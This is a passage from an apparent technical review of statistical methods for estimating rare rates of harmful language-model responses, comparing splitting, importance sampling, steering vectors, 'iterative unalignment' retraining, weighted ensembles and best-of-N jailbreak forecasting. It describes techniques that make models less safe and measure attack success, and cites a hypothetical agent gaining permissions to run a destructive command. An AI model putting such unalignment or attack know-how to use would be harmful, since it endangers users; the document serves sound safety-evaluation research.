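where the two probabilities are the chances that a response to an ordinary user and a response to an attacker score above the threshold. With η at 0.001, the estimate doubles if ordinary users' responses cross it only a thousandth as often as attackers' responses.

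The paper also doesn't describe how the program would mutate prompts in the jailbreak test. The general algorithm uses Markov chain Monte Carlo at each level, but the jailbreak data are responses from a fixed collection of attacks. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the score and the correction, and provides little evidence that a search by prompt mutation would recover the right rate.

### Which way SCARCE's guarantee points

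SCARCE comes with a theorem about how far the estimate can overshoot. Let P̂ₗ be the product of the recorded shares up to level l, and Pₗ the true probability of reaching that level. The theorem assumes that, given everything the program has seen so far, the next recorded share is on average no higher than the true one. The ratio P̂ₗ/Pₗ then can't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality turns this into a limit that covers all levels at once:

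P(P̂ₗ ≥ Pₗ/δ at any level l) ≤ δ.

With δ at 5%, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the true probability. Any unbiased estimate already satisfies this limit at a single level, but the theorem also lets the evaluator watch the run and decide when to stop without losing the guarantee.

The assumption is hard to meet with adaptive levels because the true share varies from run to run and must never fall below the recorded 0.1. Wang and colleagues accept that the error isn't guaranteed to be in the safe direction, but say that the condition held in their experiments.

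Even if the assumption holds, the theorem gives only a lower limit on the true rate, but someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs an upper limit. An estimate of 10 violations per 100,000 prompts means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 0.5 per 100,000. The paper's appendix calls the reported probability a valid upper bound, which the inequality doesn't support.

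### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu avoid the difficulty of mutating text by mutating the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They estimate the chance that a particular token becomes the model's most likely next token when the prompt is a random string. Their method, GA-AMLS, mutates the activations in the last layer, just before the model converts them into a score, called a logit, for every token.

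1. Run 65,536 random prompts through the model and record the 512 activations that each one produces.
2. Rescale the activations to remove correlations and differences in spread. Describe each rescaled number with a Student's t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does.
3. Take 2,000 of the recorded lists of activations. Score each by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A score of 0 or more means that the target token wins.
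4. Set the level so that 40% pass, copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and mutate each copy 900 times. Each mutation combines a small step towards more typical activations with random noise. The program corrects for the step with the Metropolis–Hastings rule and rejects any result below the level.
5. Repeat step 4 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares.

The mutations are valid because the program knows the formula for the fitted distribution, and it needs to recompute only the end of the model for each one. But the estimate is for the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the one that real prompts produce. Some of the activations the program reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

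The test used models with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random prompt, and target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton, who designed the test, had already measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. That many prompts would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the measured probabilities of the rarest tokens have relative errors of about 48%.

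GA-AMLS rarely returned an estimate of zero, a common failure of methods that search for prompts directly. Its estimates were roughly centred on the true values, but individual estimates could be far off. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

Repeating the runs didn't reveal these errors, because every run could give a similar estimate that was 1,000 times too low. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 cases, and repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in the errors.

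The fitted distribution seems to have caused the low estimates. The mutations were not the main problem, since the copies stopped resembling their parents within tens of steps. On random strings of hexadecimal characters, the hardest kind of prompt, the researchers varied how much probability the fitted distribution gave to extreme values and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The share was 92% with a normal distribution, 8% with the Student's t distribution used in the main tests, and zero with a distribution that allowed still more extreme values. This check covered only 12 tokens, but it shows that the estimates depend strongly on a part of the distribution that the 65,536 recorded prompts barely sample.

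### How the penalty for underestimates changes the winner

The main alternative was Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which also works on activations and tends to overestimate. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the comparison penalized underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu make that choice explicit in a new loss function, a formula that gives each estimate a penalty for its error. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

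q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The factor in front gives the same relative error about the same penalty whether q is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. The evaluator chooses α. At 1.5, estimates that are too high and too low by the same factor receive equal penalties, and at larger values underestimates cost more. With ε close to zero, the penalties are:

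| Error in the estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The choice reverses the ranking. These are the average losses in the main test, where lower is better:

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
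| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

With α at 2, a few severe underestimates dominate GA-AMLS's average, while QLD's overestimates add little to its average. With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS does better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. Its lead shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the researchers leave out the tokens with the least reliable reference values. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, or nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model.

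A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably want a large α, because an estimate 1,000 times too low could hide a serious risk. A large α would favour QLD in this test, though a method that usually overestimates still doesn't provide an upper limit. Someone comparing two versions of a model might prefer the less biased method.

### The rates at which anyone has checked the answers

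| Study | Event | True rates in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshra and colleagues | Over-long or repetitive response | High enough for direct sampling | Averages of five runs inside the 95% intervals in all four settings |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | Misread image | 0.4% on average | Averages within 0.3% of the true rate |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | Successful attack | 5% to 25% before multiplying by η | Within 2.6% of references that are uncertain by 27.9% |
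| Parulekar and Liu | One particular next token | One in 100,000 to one in a billion | Errors across tokens typically between 5-fold and more than 1,000-fold |

None of these tests checks whether a program that mutates prompts can accurately estimate the rate of harmful responses when they are rare. The method that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 estimates rare events among a model's random outputs rather than among mutated prompts.

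A suitable test could start with violations common enough to measure directly. An evaluator could choose a prompt generator and a harmful behaviour with a violation rate of about one in 1,000, and estimate that rate from about 100,000 direct samples. The evaluator could then do ten or more splitting runs with the same judge, and check whether their average agrees with the direct estimate and whether their error bars are realistic.

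## Other ways to estimate the same small probability

Splitting over prompts needs a graded score and mutations that preserve the reference distribution. Other methods do without one or both, but some need a second model that violates more often, and others rely on a curve keeping its shape beyond the data. Most of these methods hold the prompt fixed, so they estimate the per-prompt rate, v(x), rather than the violation rate, p.

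An evaluator can estimate p by drawing prompts from the reference distribution, estimating v(x) for each and averaging the results. This saves samples when violations are rare among the responses to each prompt, for example when every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. If one prompt in a million always produces a violation and the rest never do, v(x) is easy to measure, but the evaluator still has to find that prompt. Only a search over prompts, such as the splitting method of Eshra and colleagues, can help with that.

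### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a different model, the *proposal*, which violates more often than the target model, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model writes the response y to a fixed prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it. After K draws from the proposal, the estimate of v(x) is

(1/K) × Σ P(y)/Q(y), summed over the draws that are violations.

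If the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the target model to write a particular violation, each appearance of it counts as a thousandth of a violation.

A violating response y turns up in a given draw with probability Q(y) and adds P(y)/Q(y) when it does, so on average it contributes Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = P(y). Summing over all violations gives v(x), so the estimate is unbiased. This requires the proposal to be able to produce every violation that the target model can, because any violation it can't produce contributes zero instead of P(y).

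Suppose a target model produces an English insult in one of every 100,000 responses and a French insult in nine of every 100,000, so v(x) is 0.0001. Half of the proposal's responses contain an English insult and none contain a French one. As the evaluator draws more responses, the estimate converges to 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. If the proposal also produces a French insult once in a million responses, the estimate becomes unbiased, but 99.9% of batches of 1,000 responses contain no French insult and still give about 0.00001. A batch that contains one gives about 0.09, 900 times the true value.

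Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/K) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are violations, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies them. If the proposal makes every violation more likely by the same factor, χ² is zero, and 1,000 draws with r at 0.5 give a relative error of 3%. In the French example, χ² is about 405,000 and the relative error is about 2,800%. Direct sampling with 1,000 responses would have a relative error of about 300%, so the proposal is less accurate even though half its responses are violations. As with splitting, repeated runs that all miss the same violations will give similar estimates.

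Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to rare language-model outputs in 2024. They designed the next-token test that Parulekar and Liu later used. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton built proposal distributions over prompts, using gradients or Markov chain Monte Carlo to find prompts that favour the target token. Importance sampling was the most accurate approach Wu and Hilton tried.

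Importance sampling is the closest of these alternatives to splitting over prompts, because both estimate a rate over prompts. Splitting has to keep the right mix of prompts at every level, whereas importance sampling lets the search change the mix and corrects for this afterwards by weighting each prompt x by π(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the search produces x. A red-teaming program could serve as the proposal if the evaluator could compute q(x). This is hard for a program that revises its prompts over many rounds, because q(x) is then a sum over every sequence of revisions that could produce x.

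### Making the target model less safe

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal from the target model itself. They take the model's average activations on unsafe examples, subtract the average on safe ones, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. The more of the vector they add, the more harmful the responses become.

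Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target model. The first mixes the target's token probabilities into the proposal's, so the proposal can generate any response the target can. With an equal mix, the ratio P/Q for a single token can't exceed 2, but the ratios multiply, so the limit over 20 tokens is about a million. The second uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the target model for the rest, so every later ratio is 1. The researchers choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, using a search that favours proposals likely to generate the violations that matter most under the target model.

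The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 proposal samples agreed with the rates in 10,000 direct samples, and the researchers estimated a 10- to 20-fold saving.

The comparison left out every request with no violations in its 10,000 direct samples, so it is good evidence for rates down to about one in 1,000, weak evidence at one in 10,000, and no evidence below that. Several published estimates are much lower. Phi-4's estimated rate for one request was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 neutral rewordings it was 19%, so even an accurate v(x) for one wording can be a poor guide to p.

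Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful responses to build the steering vector, and violations to tune the proposal. At a violation rate of one in a million, an evaluator who has never seen the violation may have neither. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with *iterative unalignment*, which retrains the target model to violate more often without needing a violation to start from.

They begin their case for it by objecting to splitting and related methods, which often use one score both to define the event and to guide the search. They argue that a suitable score may not exist for language models, because some violations have no partial stage and nobody can compute the ideal score. So they define the violation with a yes-or-no rule and guide the training with a separate signal.

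The signal can be crude as long as it covers every important kind of violation. Suppose the violation is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive command. A signal that rewards the command alone would also favour attempts without the permissions, which wastes samples but causes no bias. Rewarding only one way of issuing the command would be worse, because the proposal might rarely generate the others.

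The objection to splitting is weaker than it seems, because an evaluator can keep a yes-or-no definition of a violation and still rank the near misses. But iterative unalignment does have an advantage when there are no near misses, because it uses the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write, while splitting can only rank responses the model did write.

In each of 300 rounds, the program samples 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts a small set of added weights to raise the signal. A penalty for moving away from the target model keeps the proposal from concentrating on a few easy violations. The program strengthens the penalty when a few responses start to carry most of the importance weight. After training, it draws new responses and applies the usual formula.

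Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Most of their events were a particular token appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens. This choice gives reliable reference values without billions of samples. The model assigns the target token a probability at every step of an ordinary response, and summing the probabilities of a first appearance gives an unbiased estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the reference values had relative errors of about 1%.

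For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of the method's estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability, with 128 samples after training. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method, including its training, used less than 1/800 of the computation that direct sampling would need.

Iterative unalignment saved less computation for events that required three tokens in a given order. When the event's probability was about one in 800,000, the method used a 35th of the computation of direct sampling. When the probability was one in 10,000, it used more than twice as much as direct sampling because of the training.

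These are the best-checked results at such low probabilities, but the events were unusually convenient because the training signal, the log-probability of the target token, measures almost directly how close the model is to producing the event. No comparable signal exists for "a response that a judge would call harmful". Still, the retraining clearly helps where small mutations don't, since the method of Dorman and colleagues found no events at such low probabilities.

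### Splitting while the model writes

An evaluator can also split half-written responses to a fixed prompt, which needs neither a proposal nor a mutator. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from physical simulation that works like this:

1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the target model extend each response by a few tokens.
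3. Sort the partial responses into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in a violation.
4. In each group, make a chosen number of copies, picking the parents at random in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of the violations.

Suppose 100 responses split into a dull group of 96 and a promising group of four. The program makes 50 copies in each group. Each dull copy has a weight of 0.0192, and each promising copy has a weight of 0.0008. If five of the promising copies end in violations, they add 0.004 to the estimate.

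Ordinary splitting discards every response below the level, but this method keeps some in every group, so it can still find a sudden violation from the dull group. The estimate can jump when it does, because that violation would add 0.0192, almost five times as much as the other five violations combined.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because resampling preserves each response's expected weight and every token comes from the target model. The grouping affects only the estimate's precision. A harm score gives little information about the first few words of a response, so their best version first groups responses by the model's internal activations and switches to the score later.

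The main test used a 33-million-parameter story model and counted toxic stories as violations. For one story opening, about a million direct samples gave an estimated probability of 1.24 in 100,000. With one of the groupings, the average of 40 weighted-ensemble runs was within 1% of that estimate.

This agreement was partly luck. The direct samples contained only about 13 toxic stories, so the reference estimate has a relative error of 28%. The runs had a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the true value, so even their average has a relative error of about 26%. Direct sampling with the same 14,336 samples per run would have had a standard deviation of about 2.4 times the true value, so the method needed roughly half as many samples for the same precision. With the harm score alone, it needed more than twice as many samples as direct sampling.

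On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the results in three categories were as follows. Each average comes from five runs of 1,024 samples.

| Category | Rate in 10,000 direct samples | Weighted-ensemble average | Spread between runs, relative to the true rate | Expected relative error of direct sampling with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 20% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 20% | 16% |
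| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 27% | 62% |

Only the rarest of the three categories shows a gain over plain counting.

A weighted ensemble also makes it easy to change the definition of a violation after the run. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and rescored the same stories. Estimates from three of their four groupings stayed within about 2% of the new reference. Two methods whose proposals were aimed at the original threshold gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely generated the milder stories that now counted as violations.

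One of those two was Angell and colleagues' steered proposal, and the other was *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, from Zhao and colleagues' *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). It trains a helper function to predict from a partial response how the finished one will score, and copies the partial responses predicted to score well. On toxic stories, the trained helper cut the samples needed for a tight estimate by orders of magnitude. Yang and colleagues point out, though, that when the goal is a yes-or-no event, training the helper requires examples of that event. On the requests to Llama, with the same 1,024 samples, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates 54% and 79% too low for the first two categories and found no violations in the third.

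### Extrapolating a curve

We can also extrapolate from measurements of common events by assuming that the curve they follow continues to the rare case. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve where there is no data.

**The riskiest prompt.** Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) asks how high v(x) will be for the worst prompt among the many that a deployed model receives. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with v(x) at or below τ, then the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

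1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

When τ is higher than every value in the evaluation sample, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives zero. According to extreme-value theory, the upper tails of many distributions follow a few standard shapes, so we can fit one of these shapes to the highest observed values and use it to estimate the tail beyond them.

Suppose 10% of evaluated prompts have a v(x) above one in a million, 1% above one in 100,000 and 0.1% above one in 10,000. These points form a straight line on log-log axes, and extending it predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has a v(x) above 1%. A set of 100,000 prompts then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt. The true curve must eventually fall below the line, because the line also implies that one prompt in ten million has a v(x) above 100%. The line predicts too few prompts with a high v(x) if users bring a kind of prompt that the sample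 lacked, such as a newly published jailbreak.

The fit needs v(x) for every prompt in the sample. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful response, which leaves out every other way of violating. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates of v(x). They fitted the curve to 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split and the "true" values came from the same estimator.

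**Many attempts at one request.** Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered within N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has a fixed success probability per attempt and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. An evaluator makes n attempts at each request, fits α and β to the counts, and predicts the share for a larger N as

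1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α,

where S is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first n attempts. If S is 70% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction is 85% after 1,000 attempts and 92% after 10,000. A smaller α means that more requests have success probabilities near zero, so the curve rises more slowly.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes a request will never succeed if its first 100 attempts fail, was off by 12 points. SABER's largest error was 6 points.

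The formula always rises to 100%. If a tenth of the requests can never succeed, the true curve flattens at 90% but the prediction keeps rising, and 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish impossible requests from very hard ones. Judge errors raise the measured success rate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless responses 63% of the time. This test also covered only a tenfold extrapolation, with success rates between 72% and 100%. The lowest rate listed for the paper's other tests was 62.5%, so they provide no evidence about small probabilities either.

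**From a less safe model to a safer one.** If safety training has made a violation rare, the model from before the training may still produce it fairly often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, blend the two models by combining their token probabilities:

log p_a = log p_before + a × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant.

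Setting a to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond undoing the training and make violations even more common than in the earlier model. The logarithm of the violation rate often follows a roughly straight line as a changes, so an older method, logit-path extrapolation, measures the rate at several values of a and extends the line to the model of interest.

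ALE needs the violation rate at only one value of a. The violation rate is the sum of the probabilities of all violating responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of their log-probabilities. The program can compute each slope exactly from the two models' token probabilities. To choose a, it scans how far the blend has moved from the earlier model, which requires no labels, and aims for the highest violation rate at which the line is still straight.

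In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At a = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the trained model would be

0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

A slope 10% lower would more than double that estimate, because the line has to cover 5.5 units.

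The researchers checked 41 rates against direct counts, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three. They also used each batch for importance sampling. On longer pieces of code, where a failure can take several forms, the two estimates sometimes differed enormously:

| Failures of the target also seen in the amplified batch | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
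|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 times too high | 77 times too low |
| 12% | 8 times too low | 24 times too low |
| 90% | 5 times too high | 1.3 times too high |

The line flattens near the top because a rate can't exceed 100%, so a slope measured there is too shallow and the estimate for the safe model is too high. It flattens near the bottom if one kind of failure becomes more common as a increases and another doesn't. The second kind may account for most of the safe model's failures but hardly appear in the amplified batch, which makes the estimate too low. A large gap between the extrapolation and the importance-sampling estimate is a warning of either problem, though both estimates can also be wrong together.

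### Bounds instead of estimates

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on v(x) rather than a single best estimate. The upper limit comes from the standard Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution. If none of n direct samples is a violation, the 95% interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This upper limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because the interval allows for error on both sides. The interval assumes only that the samples are independent and the judge is correct.

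When direct samples contain no violations, the lower end of that interval is zero. To raise it, the researchers search the tree of possible responses. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of its token probabilities. When the judge finds a partial response harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total can't exceed v(x), because the program counts each harmful branch only once and any harmful branches it hasn't found could only increase the total.

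The program explores likely branches first and favours those whose activations resemble harmful responses. If the activations are a poor guide, the limit is less useful but still correct. The proof requires that once a response is harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes after. Keyword lists, which the researchers used in most of their tests, meet this condition, but a judge that passes a response because the model later retracts its harmful opening would not.

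The drawback is a very wide range. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the range for v(x) ran from 4 in 10 million to 5% for one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B. For a request to Phi-4, it ran from 2 in 100 trillion to 26%, an upper limit that corresponds to only 12 responses. More computation can only raise the lower limit, but the researchers don't show how close it comes to the true rate.

The tree search can't easily provide a small upper limit on v(x) as well. To show that v(x) is below one in a million, it would have to explore harmless responses that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability. A developer who needs an upper limit for a release decision still has to use direct sampling. The tree search is better suited to proving that a violation is possible, and it supplies an example.

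### The methods compared

| Method | Quantity estimated | Access needed | Unbiased? | Main way of failing | Rarest probability checked against ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | p | Responses, a graded score and valid mutations | Yes with fixed levels, nearly with adaptive ones | The score leads away from most violations | Only rates that direct sampling could measure |
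| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | v(x) | Model weights and examples of harm | Yes, if the proposal covers every violation | The proposal rarely writes some violations | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | v(x) | Model weights and a training signal | Yes, if the proposal covers every violation | The signal overlooks some violations | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
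| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | v(x) | Partial responses, and activations for the best version | Yes | Poor grouping makes rare, large jumps | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Extreme-value fit (Jones and colleagues) | Highest v(x) among future prompts | Estimates of v(x) for a sample of prompts | No | Future prompts differ from the sample | In the test by Angell and colleagues, none |
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | Share of requests answered within N attempts | Responses only | No | Some requests can never succeed | None that was rare (lowest listed: 62.5%) |
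| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | v(x) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | No | The line bends between the two models | A few in 100,000 |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Lower limit on v(x) | Token probabilities and activations | No, but never too high | The limit is far below the true rate | None |
| Direct sampling | p or v(x) | Responses only | Yes | The sample contains no violations | Supplies the ground truth itself |
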